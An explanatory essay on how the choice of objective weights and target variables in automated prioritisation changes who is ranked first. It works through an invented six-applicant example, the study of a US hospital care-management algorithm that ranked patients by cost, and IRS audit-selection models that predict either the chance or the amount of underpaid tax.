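# How the choice of objective weights changes whom an automated system puts first

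## How a weighted score ranks people

Prioritisation means putting people in order when there are too few places, inspections or minutes of attention for everyone. Hospitals do it when they offer organs, tax agencies when they choose whom to audit, and housing offices when flats run short. Software now does much of this ordering. Its designers give it an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise. When several outcomes matter, they must also choose weights, the numbers that set how much each outcome counts relative to the others. Changing the weights can change who ranks first, even if every recorded fact about every person stays the same.

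Public agencies have adopted these tools quickly. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe homelessness services in North America that use risk predictions to decide who gets priority for housing, and public schools that use similar tools to choose which pupils get help to stay in school. In their model, N people each need at most one unit from a budget of B units, and some go without because B is smaller than N.

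Because there are too few places for everyone, a cut-off in the ranking determines who gets one. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) defines this cut-off as a threshold score, set at the level that exactly fills the places. The score a person needs therefore depends on the competition. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the same point about university admissions in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A school with k slots and N applicants has to choose by comparing applicants with one another, so Dawes concluded that a ranking is exactly what it needs. The school still needs a way to produce that ranking.

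### The weighted sum

The usual way to get one is to multiply each outcome by its weight and add up:

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3

Here x1, x2 and x3 are one person's recorded scores on three outcomes. The weights w1, w2 and w3 are the same for everybody, none of them is negative, and they add to 1. Adding to 1 is a convention, because doubling every weight doubles every score and does not change the order. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, call the weighted sum the earliest and probably the most widely used method for decisions with several criteria. They warn that if the columns are in different units, such as dollars and days in hospital, the sum amounts to "adding apples and oranges". Somebody must first put the columns on a common scale, and that step matters nearly as much as the weights do.

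A weighted sum lets a high score on one outcome make up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.7 for illness and 0.2 for poverty, one point of illness counts as much as 3.5 points of poverty, for every person and at every level. Under strict priority classes, by contrast, no amount of poverty lifts anyone out of a lower class. A designer who trains a model to predict a single recorded outcome has in effect given that outcome a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

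In this invented example, a city office has six applicants for two places on a support programme. The office scores each applicant out of 100 on health need (how ill they are), economic vulnerability (how badly a loss of income would hurt them) and reputational exposure (how much public embarrassment the office risks if the case goes wrong). A higher score means a stronger claim. The three right-hand columns of the table show each applicant's total score under three sets of weights, with the weights listed in the order health, economic, reputational.

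| | Health need | Economic vulnerability | Reputational exposure | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 30 | 10 | **70** | 40 | 28 |
| Ben | 40 | 90 | 20 | 48 | **73** | 31 |
| Carla | 30 | 40 | 95 | 38.5 | 43.5 | **76.5** |
| Dev | 70 | 70 | 30 | **66** | **66** | 42 |
| Eli | 60 | 55 | 50 | 58 | 55.5 | **52.5** |
| Fay | 20 | 20 | 15 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 |

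Ana's score of 70 in the first column is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 10. Ana and Dev get the places when health counts most, Ben and Dev when economic vulnerability does, and Carla and Eli when the office's embarrassment does. Eli gets a place with 52.5 points under the last set of weights, even though his 58 points under the first set were not enough.

Equal weights are as much a decision as any other set, because they count a point of illness the same as a point of embarrassment or a point of poverty. With a third on each outcome, Dev comes first with 56.7, and Carla and Eli tie for the other place at exactly 55. Chen and Jagadish (2026) state in *The General Stability of Ranking* that the choice of weights is a judgment about relative importance and that the data do not settle it.

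### Switching points

Ben overtakes Ana at some point between the first set of weights and the second. We can find that point by holding the reputational weight at 0.1 and calling the health weight w, which leaves 0.9 − w for economic vulnerability.

- Ana scores 90w + 30(0.9 − w) + 1, which is 28 + 60w.
- Ben scores 40w + 90(0.9 − w) + 2, which is 83 − 50w.

Ana and Ben have equal scores when 110w = 55, so their switching point is w = 0.5, where both have 58 points. Dev scores 66 at every w because his health and economic scores are the same, and Eli has 57 at the tie. The swap between Ana and Ben therefore happens at the cut-off, with Ana taking the second place when w is above 0.5 and Ben taking it when w is below 0.5. Dev keeps a place at every value of w from 0 to 0.9.

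The switching point of 0.5 assumes that reputational exposure has a weight of 0.1. If the office drops that objective, the switching point rises to about 0.55. In general, Ana and Ben tie whenever 5·w1 = 6·w2 + w3. Chen and Jagadish describe the general case, in which each pair of items has a boundary in the space of possible weights where their scores are equal. These boundaries divide the space into regions, one for each ranking. In their example, a hiring committee scores candidates on aptitude and experience. Candidate A has 97 and 95, and candidate B has 99 and 89. With weights of 0.7 for aptitude and 0.3 for experience, A leads by 96.4 to 96. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, B leads by 97 to 96.6. The two candidates tie when aptitude has a weight of 0.75.

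When there is more than one place, changing the weights can have stranger effects than a single swap. Suppose the office raises the weight on reputational exposure from zero and splits the remaining weight evenly between the other two outcomes.

| Weight on reputational exposure | Who gets the two places |
|---|---|
| below 0.20 | Dev and Ben |
| 0.20 to 0.33 | Dev and Eli |
| 0.33 to about 0.38 | Dev and Carla |
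| above about 0.38 | Carla and Eli |

As a single weight moves steadily in one direction, Eli gets a place, loses it to Carla, and then gets one back at Dev's expense. This can happen because, as Chen and Jagadish note, the set of weights that keep a given item in the top k need not be convex, so it can have gaps. An auditor who finds the same person selected at both a low and a high weight has not shown that the person would be selected at every weight in between.

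Fay cannot get either of the two places under any set of weights. Ben, Carla, Dev and Eli each have more points than she has on all three outcomes, and no weight is negative, so all four always rank above her. Decision theorists call this dominance. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, illustrate it with a buyer choosing one of eight cars. Car 2 scores higher than car 1 on every attribute, so no sensible buyer would choose car 1 at any weights. When there are two places, an applicant with only one dominating rival can still get a place. A seventh applicant with scores of 69, 69 and 29 would trail Dev on every outcome but take second place at weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with 65 points against 58 for Ana and Ben. An applicant with at least as many dominating rivals as there are places is shut out at all weights. An applicant can also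 be shut out without being dominated, because different rivals can win at different weights. With one place and two outcomes, for example, an applicant with scores of 40 and 40 always loses either to a rival with 100 and 0 or to one with 0 and 100. To get a place, Fay needs more places to be available, corrections to her records if they are wrong, or the addition of an outcome that the office has left out.

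### Whose reputation?

In the example, Carla's 95 measures the office's exposure to bad publicity. A local paper has perhaps already written about her, and a mistake in her case would make the front page. Only Fay is less ill than Carla, and Ben, Dev and Eli are all in a weaker economic position. Giving weight to exposure counts the interest of the office that decides, and Carla benefits only incidentally.

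"Reputational exposure" could also mean harm to the person's own standing. Someone whose neighbours would suspect them of cheating after an inspection has a great deal to lose, as does a nurse who would lose a licence if an illness went untreated. Weighting this kind of harm counts the interest of the person in the queue, as weighting illness or poverty does. The formula is the same for both meanings, but the people who score high often differ, since the applicant with most to lose from a false accusation may be unknown to the press. Using "reputational exposure" only for the deciding body, and "the person's own standing" for the other meaning, avoids confusion.

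An office could defend the first reading by saying that a scandal would reduce its funding and so harm future clients. This argument is respectable, but it turns the embarrassment column into a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one, in this case harm to other clients. The office would then need evidence that headlines track that harm closely enough to justify the weight on embarrassment. At weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, one point of embarrassment outweighs three points of illness.

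### Stated weights and actual influence

Health need may not have the most influence on a ranking even if its published weight is 0.6, because its influence also depends on how widely the health scores are spread. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the places to Dev (66 points) and Ana (64). If the staff who assess health are reluctant to score anybody below 50, they might compress the same differences in illness into the upper half of the scale, so that a score of x becomes 50 + x/2. Ana's 90 then becomes 95, and Ben's 40 becomes 70. The health term is now 0.6 × (50 + x/2), or 30 + 0.3x. Everyone receives the 30, so only the 0.3x affects the order. Halving the spread of the health scores has therefore had the same effect on the order as halving their weight. With the stated weights unchanged, Dev now has 75 points, Ben 71, Eli 69.5 and Ana 67, so Ana falls to fourth and loses her place to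 Ben.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, worked this out for composite indices, the league tables that add up several indicators of a country or a university. As a simple measure of influence, they use the squared correlation between a column and the final score. In their opening example, a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two each have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, publications have an influence of 0.778 and each of the others 0.016. The dean can fix this by standardising, which rescales every column to the same variance. But correlation can also make influence unequal. If all the variances are equal, and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other but not with publications, each of them has an influence of 0.657 and publications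 only 0.227, because the two correlated columns reinforce each other in the total.

The six applicants show a milder version of this effect. When each outcome has a weight of one third, the squared correlation with the total is 0.40 for economic vulnerability, 0.26 for reputational exposure and 0.17 for health need. Health need happens to correlate negatively with reputational exposure in this group (−0.34), so the two partly cancel in the total. Spread does not explain the gap between health need and economic vulnerability, because their scores have almost the same spread.

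Real indices show gaps between weight and influence that are at least as large. Paruolo and his colleagues measure influence in these indices more generally, as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a column fixed. The 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by life expectancy, education and income, had weights from 11% to 33%, yet its four indicators were about equally influential. Paruolo and his colleagues call those weights "little more than cosmetic". In a 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 0.20 but an influence, on a comparable scale, of 0.09. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", although fixing the first would have removed about two thirds of the index's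 variance and fixing the second less than a tenth.

A designer also cannot always adjust the weights to give each measure its stated influence. The same study calculated the weights needed to do this in five of the indices, and in four of them some weights were negative, so a country or university would lose points for doing well on those measures. Rescaling each column to run from its lowest to its highest value is common but does not help much, because it equalises the ranges but leaves the variances different, and one extreme case squeezes everybody else together.

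The stated weights still give the exact rate at which units in one recorded column offset units in another. But people read weights as statements of importance, and a column's importance depends on who else is in the pool. An office that publishes its weights without the spread and correlation of its columns tells applicants less than they are likely to think.

### When the weights hardly matter

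There is an old and serious argument that disputes over weights are mostly wasted effort. S. S. Wilks proved the central result in 1938, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. As Wainer (1976) restates it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, virtually any weighting gives the same predictions when there are enough variables, all scored in the same direction and positively correlated with one another.

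It is easy to see why. Standardise the three columns and let every pair of them correlate at ρ. The correlation between the score at 0.7/0.2/0.1 and the score at 0.2/0.7/0.1 is then

(0.29 + 0.71ρ) / (0.54 + 0.46ρ)

where 0.29 is the sum of the products of matching weights and 0.54 is the sum of the squares of either set. If the columns are unrelated, the two scores correlate at only 0.54. At ρ = 0.5 the figure is 0.84, and at ρ = 0.8 it is 0.94. When ill people are also poor people, it makes little difference to the list whether the office ranks by illness or by poverty. With more columns and weights spread thinly across them, both sums shrink and ρ takes over sooner, which is why Wilks needed many columns.

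The best-known evidence comes from Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, who took five data sets in which judges had predicted some result, such as students' grades, and built ten thousand formulas for each, using weights of random size but the right sign. For first-year grades at Illinois, the judges' predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.33 on average, the random formulas at 0.51, equal weights at 0.60 and the best possible weights at 0.69. Dawes argued that knowing which variables to look at matters far more than fine-tuning their weights. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) takes the argument furthest, concluding that when an organisation picks from the top of a list, the order stays almost constant whatever the weights.

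The weak point is the condition that the columns rise and fall together. In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, McClelland (1978) accepted the mathematics but denied that it fits most decisions. Decisions are hard because desirable attributes conflict. Once the dominated options are removed, a candidate with more of one attribute generally has less of another, so the correlations turn negative. In one typical case, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a correlation of −0.93 between the two attributes, equal weights explained only 12.4% of the variance in the true scores.

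McClelland's argument fits the choice of a single option better than it fits a queue. As the seventh applicant showed, someone with one dominating rival can still win a place when there are several places, so an office with five hundred places cannot strike out everyone who has such a rival. The relevant correlation for the office is closer to the one across all its applicants. Its sign depends on the pool, and the office can check it. Among the six applicants, health need and economic vulnerability correlate at 0.10, which is much too low to rely on Wilks's result.

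Two sets of weights can produce highly correlated scores and still select different people. In Stillwell and Edwards's car example, the buyer's true weights and equal weights give scores that correlate at 0.90 across the four cars left after the dominated ones are removed, yet they put different cars first. For a larger group, suppose that two sets of weights produce normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9, and that a tenth of applicants can have places. About three in ten of those who get a place under one set would lose it under the other. The people affected are mostly those near the cut-off, where small differences in score decide who gets a place.

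Lowering the health weight from 0.52 to 0.48, with the reputational weight still at 0.1, moves Ana from second place with 59.2 points to fourth with 56.8, and Ben takes second. Yet the two lists of scores correlate at more than 0.99 and look the same as a whole. The correlation reflects the whole list, including the distance between Dev and Fay, which was never in doubt. Chen and Jagadish therefore let the user specify which changes count. If ten applicants are admitted, for example, a user might count a swap between ranks 10 and 11, which changes who gets in, but not one between ranks 1 and 2.

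Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, suggest that whoever publishes a ranking should look within the range of acceptable weights for a set where small changes would not alter the ranking. This is sound but limited advice for a body that has to defend its list. Chen and Jagadish add that a stable ranking is not necessarily the right one. The office could move its health weight from 0.5 to 0.6, well clear of the tie, and Ana would be second by 6.5 points, but moving it to 0.4 would put Ben second by the same margin.

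## A US hospital programme: ranking patients by cost or by illness

Unlike the invented office, designers of real systems often set weights without writing them down, by choosing a target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The best-documented example comes from American hospitals that buy software to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. They are expensive, so most patients cannot have a place.

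*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely sold software product at a large academic hospital. The study used records from 2013 to 2015 on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, all insured. Each year the software gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which cover age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward for enrolment anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked their own doctors to consider enrolment.

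At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and poorer kidney function than White patients with the same score. A healthier White patient could therefore rank ahead of a sicker Black patient.

### Why cost lowered Black patients' rank

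The software was built to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and by that measure it treated Black and White patients alike. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, spending that year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found little wrong.

The gap arises because less is spent on care for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference was $1,801 a year. Matching patients on their specific illnesses narrowed it to $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes: poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments or to get away from work and children, Black patients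 have less trust in the health system, and doctors may treat them differently. Whatever the causes, the model ranks patients by expected cost, so it tends to place Black patients below equally ill White patients. More accurate cost predictions would not correct this, because Black patients' costs are in fact lower at the same level of illness.

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulated exchange of patients, not from retraining the software. The researchers compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it and, if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, gave that patient the place. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The exchange never admits a White patient from below the cut-off, however ill.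 It also relies on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows at the time of scoring. The rise to 46.5% therefore measures the health gap at the cut-off in terms of places. A model that predicts illness produces a Black share well below 46.5%.

### Three targets on the same records

The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same records, again without race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. Each model put all the weight on one outcome. The table describes the top 3% under each model, among patients whose records were not used in training.

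| Target variable | Black patients, as a share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | **26.7%** | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** |

Black patients made up 11.9% of the records and had more illnesses on average, so they made up more than 11.9% of the patients each model selected. The 14.1% for total cost differs from the earlier 17.7% because the researchers trained this model on the hospital's own patients, while the commercial model was trained on a national sample.

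Moving all the weight from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group and reduced the group's share of total spending from 16.5% to 12.1%. More surprisingly, the group's share of avoidable costs, which a care programme has some hope of preventing, was only half a percentage point lower. That difference is within sampling error.

The three sets of predictions were also highly correlated. As the argument of Wilks and Dawes would suggest, choosing among them made little difference to how well outcomes were predicted, but it still changed which patients were at the top of the list.

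Optum, the company that developed the software, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was one of many elements in the selection, and the doctor's expertise was the most important. In the hospital's records, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, which is too close to the real figure to tell apart. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%. Doctors could depart from the score, but their decisions and the programme's eligibility rules together changed the share of Black patients very little.

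Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

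### Weights between the extremes

An index that combines health and cost needs weights, and the three-way comparison had covered only the extremes. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) let the weights take any value in between. They used the public version of the hospital's data, a semi-synthetic set that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients. Its artificial records closely resemble the real ones. Models trained on the artificial records give results similar but not identical to those in the original table.

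The researchers' "index model" uses the weighted sum from the office example, but replaces the recorded scores with each patient's predicted total cost, avoidable cost and number of active chronic conditions. They acknowledge that the results depend on which common scale is used, such as percentiles. A designer could instead combine the recorded outcomes first and train one model to predict the combined value. With ordinary linear regression, both methods give the same scores.

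To measure how many people the weights affect, the researchers define multi-target ambiguity as the share of all patients in the sample who get a place under some weights but not others. In the office example it would be five out of six, since only Fay's result never changes.

The researchers find each patient's best and worst possible ranks with an integer program, a kind of optimisation in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. They can solve it separately for each patient. Every other patient has a variable that equals 1 if they rank above the patient being tested and 0 if not, and constraints force these variables to agree with the weighted scores. The solver first looks for permitted weights that minimise the number of 1s, and that number plus one is the patient's best rank. It then looks for permitted weights that maximise the number of 1s, which gives the worst rank in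 the same way. If the best rank falls inside the cut-off and the worst falls outside, the patient's selection depends on the weights.

Testing each target alone would miss some of these cases. Ben, in the office example, ranks fourth whether health need or reputational exposure has all the weight. With 0.8 on health need and 0.2 on reputational exposure, he drops to fifth, because Carla now ranks above him, along with Ana, Dev and Eli. A blend can also raise someone's rank. In an experiment with artificial targets, Watson-Daniels and colleagues made one target favour the young and the other favour the old, and placed a protected group mostly in middle age. Each target alone left out much of that group, but a blend of the two included it.

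A second integer program searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients into the top 3%. Those weights were 0.05 on total cost, 0 on avoidable cost and 0.95 on chronic conditions, which is very close to predicting illness alone. Across the models, the share of Black patients varied by more than ten percentage points, while the selected group's share of costs or illnesses varied by less than five. The researchers call the blend a "best of both worlds" solution. But a hospital would also have to defend the search's objective of selecting as many Black patients as possible. The same method could find the weights that capture the most avoidable cost, and those would probably be different.

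Across all possible weights, nearly 5% of patients were selected under some weights but not others. The researchers also fixed one target at a time and compared every linear model that predicted it almost as well as the best one. Selection then varied for slightly over 2% of patients when the target was total cost, and just over 1% when it was chronic conditions. They conclude that the choice of target affects considerably more people than the choice among models that predict about equally well.

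As the paper defines them, however, these percentages have different denominators. The 5% is a share of all patients and counts people who can move in either direction, while the 1% to 2% is a share of the available places and counts only patients whom the best model selects and a near-equal model would drop. With 1,000 patients and 30 places, 5% would be 50 people and 2% would be less than one person, so it would be wrong to say that changing the target affects two to five times as many patients. The conclusion probably still holds, because the smaller figure would be even smaller as a share of all patients.

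When there were places for the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every weighting. The proportion was lower with fewer places, so the choice of weights affects a larger share of the list at a cut-off like the hospital's own, the top 3%. A hospital that cannot agree on its weights could still immediately enrol the patients selected under every weighting and debate only the remaining places.

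Models can agree on whom to put first and still miss patients who become seriously ill. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same semi-synthetic data to predict whether patients would have at least a set number of chronic illnesses in the following year. They generated many near-equal models by four methods. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of the patients who did become that ill got no place under any model. There were often too few places for all of them, but the same people missed out each time. Any two models gave a patient the same result about 95% of the time. Re-weighting the three targets would not necessarily help these patients, because all the predictions use the same records. If a patient's past claims show no sign of future illness, every weighting may rank that patient low.

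### Measurement error or choice of values?

Some researchers would deny that this case is about weights. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues classify it as "label bias", meaning that the target variable mismeasures the outcome of interest. On this view, everybody wanted to help the sickest patients, but cost was a bad measure of sickness, so the remedy was a better measure and nobody's values had to change. The software's stated goal, to predict complex health needs, supports this reading.

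UnitedHealth Group, whose product it was, described the goal differently. In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company responded that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". If cost was the objective and not a proxy for something else, there was no error to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice of cost reasonable, because these programmes exist partly to save money.

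This defence holds for some uses of a cost forecast. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that insurers can use projected spending to set prices and reserves, but that it may be the wrong criterion for finding people who would benefit from more care. For a care programme, the defence is weak even if the only aim is to save money. The programme saves only the spending it prevents, so a patient whose large bill is unavoidable offers no saving. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care management works mainly by preventing crises that end in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

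At least one budget-conscious programme had already drawn this conclusion. Community Care of North Carolina manages care for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. In *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, DuBard and Jackson (2018) describe how it developed an "Impactability Score", which predicts achievable savings, by comparing actual with expected spending for 23,455 past patients. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) identifies a further flaw in using recorded cost as a target. A programme needs to know what patients would cost without its help, but the records include people whose costs it may already have changed. This can have only a slight effect in the public hospital data, because about 0.9% of the records belong to enrolled patients.

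Part of the racial disparity was therefore a mistake whether the goal was to save money or to treat illness. Even a budget holder who cared only about money would have reason to switch from total cost to avoidable cost, and in the three-way comparison that switch raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%. The further rise to 26.7% under the illness model is harder to call a correction, because the avoidable-cost model captured more avoidable cost and the illness model captured more illness. To choose between them, a hospital must decide how much weight to give to preventing an admission relative to getting more attention for a chronic condition. A tax agency makes a similar decision when it chooses between counting errors and counting dollars.

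This division is rough, because both targets are imperfect measures. People without a regular doctor may use emergency departments more, and a count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. Improving the measures would change the percentages, but the hospital would still have to choose. Despite the label they give the case, Coots and colleagues also recommend that designers say openly what each outcome is worth, estimate the effects of different algorithms and confront the trade-offs.

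### What programmes predict now

Some newer programmes have dropped cost as the target. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) describes a model at UCLA Health, a hospital and clinic network in California, that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. Its 144 inputs include a measure of how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. Deprivation counts only as far as it helps to predict hospital use and has no weight of its own in the objective, so a poor patient who is predicted to stay out of hospital gets no priority for being poor. Potentially preventable admissions fell by 27% after the programme began, but the trial did not compare this target with any other.

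*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a statistic called AEquity for checking a target before anyone uses it. The statistic is based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. It differed by 0.47 between high-risk Black and White patients when the target was total cost, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the target was chronic conditions. A hospital could use such a test to reject a target that works differently for different groups, though it would still have to decide how much savings should count.

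A bigger change is to rank patients by how much the programme would help them. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, say that ranking by risk is still the most common approach. They compared it with ranking by benefit among 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, all in the top 30% for risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Some clinics kept ranking these patients by that risk, while others switched to ranking them by how much a care team was predicted to reduce it.

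When the researchers applied both rankings to the same patients, only 20.4% of those who appeared in either top third appeared in both. Two unrelated rankings would produce about the same overlap, 20%. The patients who moved up tended to have newer diagnoses and fewer conditions, but more practical problems, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a medicine or a recent loss of reliable access to food. Those who moved down had more chronic conditions and had used hospitals more.

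The clinics that ranked by benefit had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected, from a base of 187.5. Such a large effect should be treated with caution, partly because the health system and its contractor, Waymark, chose which clinics would switch, and not at random. All but one of the study's authors work for Waymark, which could profit from the algorithm. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. About 31% of the patients took part, and the estimated effect on them, 208.4 fewer visits and stays, would explain a drop of only about 64 across the whole group. The rest would have to come from patients who did not take part. A randomised test would be more convincing. Marafino, Plimier and Kipnis (2025) report one of a similar benefit score in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*, with 9,959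 lower-risk patients at Kaiser Permanente hospitals.

The two lists overlap little, whatever the size of that effect. A hospital might switch its target from cost to illness to reach sicker patients. If it then switched from illness to benefit, many of those patients could move back down the list.

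## US tax audits: counting errors or counting dollars

Being at the top of a tax agency's list is a burden because it leads to an audit, whereas a patient at the top of a hospital's list gets extra care. The US federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audited roughly one in 200 individual returns for 2014. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), even an audit by mail takes a taxpayer about 30 hours, and the IRS often holds back the refund until the audit ends. Ranking mistakes in a care programme mainly harm the ill people it leaves out, but mistakes in an audit list harm the honest taxpayers who are on it.

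### How the IRS chooses

The IRS keeps the details of its methods for selecting returns secret so that taxpayers cannot use them to avoid audits. Since the 1970s it has used statistical models to estimate which returns are likely to contain errors. Fixed rules flag other returns, and a few cases come from informants.

Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that was worth up to $6,143 in 2014. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no income tax. A system called the Dependent Database checks claims against records such as birth certificates and custody decisions, scores their risk, and selects returns to audit without human review. It chose about three quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014. The IRS conducted 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail.

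Ordinary audits reveal errors only on returns the IRS already suspected, so they are poor evidence about how other ways of selecting returns would perform. The agency therefore also audits a random sample each year. Examiners check these returns almost line by line and record the correct tax, including for people no model would have picked. The sample for 2010 to 2014 contains 71,878 returns, each of which represents a known number of similar ones. Researchers can rank these returns under different objectives and add up what each ranking would have found. Examiners miss some evasion, especially by the very rich, so the records understate how much that group evades.

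### Two returns, four objectives

Suppose a cleaner has claimed a credit for a nephew, and there is a 90% chance that the claim is wrong because he lived elsewhere for most of the year. Correcting it would recover $1,000. There is also a 20% chance that a builder left some cash jobs off a return, in which case the unpaid tax would be $20,000. Checking the cleaner's claim by mail costs the agency $25, and visiting the builder costs $400.

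| Objective | Cleaner | Builder | Audited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | **90%** | 20% | Cleaner |
| Expected dollars | $900 | **$4,000** | Builder |
| Expected dollars minus audit cost | $875 | **$3,600** | Builder |
| Expected dollars per dollar of audit cost | **$36** | $10 | Cleaner |

If the agency ranks returns by expected dollars, the builder stays ahead of the cleaner until the chance that the builder has hidden income falls below 4.5%. The agency could also value both errors and money by counting each error it finds as worth a fixed sum on top of the tax recovered. The cleaner then goes first only if that sum is more than about $4,400.

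Subtracting the cost of each audit from its expected gain still puts the builder first, because both costs are small compared with the gains. Dividing the gain by the cost puts the cleaner first. Subtraction makes sense when the agency can do a fixed number of audits, and division makes sense when it has a fixed budget. With $400, the agency can visit one builder and expect $4,000, or write to 16 people like the cleaner and expect $14,400. An agency judged on how many audits it completes would also choose the 16 letters.

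### Chance or amount

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared the first two objectives on the random audits. They developed models on three quarters of the returns and tested them on the rest, scaled up to represent all US taxpayers. Some models predicted the chance that a return understated the tax by at least $200, and others predicted the amount understated. They then selected the 0.644% of returns that each model ranked highest. This share matches the IRS's average audit rate in those years and comes to about 1.1 million audits a year.

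The linear model in the table resembles the kind the IRS has traditionally used. Random forests and gradient boosting are more flexible methods that combine many decision trees.

| Ranking | Underpaid tax found | Audits finding no significant error | Cost to the IRS | Who gets audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, linear model | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn | Rate rises with income |
| Chance, random forest | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn | Lower-middle and middle incomes |
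| Chance, gradient boosting | $4.05bn | 4.2% | $0.08bn | Mostly middle incomes |
| Amount, random forest | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn | Rate rises with income |
| Amount, gradient boosting | $10.20bn | 20.0% | $0.50bn | Rate rises with income |
| Perfect knowledge of amounts | $29.40bn | 0% | $0.33bn | Rate mostly rises with income |

Switching the random forest from predicting the chance of an underpayment to predicting its amount more than tripled the money found and moved the audits towards high earners. When it predicted chance, it selected 5.6% of the underpayers who reported incomes of about $26,000 to $36,000, 0.2% of those who reported about $86,000 to $126,000, and none of those who reported more. Yet in the random audits, errors of over $200 became more common as income rose, and the average error was largest in the top tenth.

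Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high-income returns are harder to predict. A model would then rate few of those returns as almost certain to be wrong, even though many contain errors, and an audit list that covers less than 1% of taxpayers has room only for the near-certain cases. This probably also explains why the linear model, which was worse at finding errors, found twice as much money as the random forest that predicted the chance of an error.

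The threshold for what counts as an error also affects who is audited. Raising it from $200 to $5,000 pushed the random forest's audits even further down the income range. The audits moved almost entirely to high earners only at a threshold of $10,000, where revenue reached about $10.1 billion, close to the revenue from the models that predicted amounts.

The researchers also tried to make the error-counting model fairer without changing its objective. When they trained it to catch the same share of underpayers in every income group, revenue fell to $0.69 billion, and the final list still did not meet that standard. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced revenue much less, to $3.00 billion. Predicting the amount of underpayment came closer to the ideal list and found over three times as much revenue.

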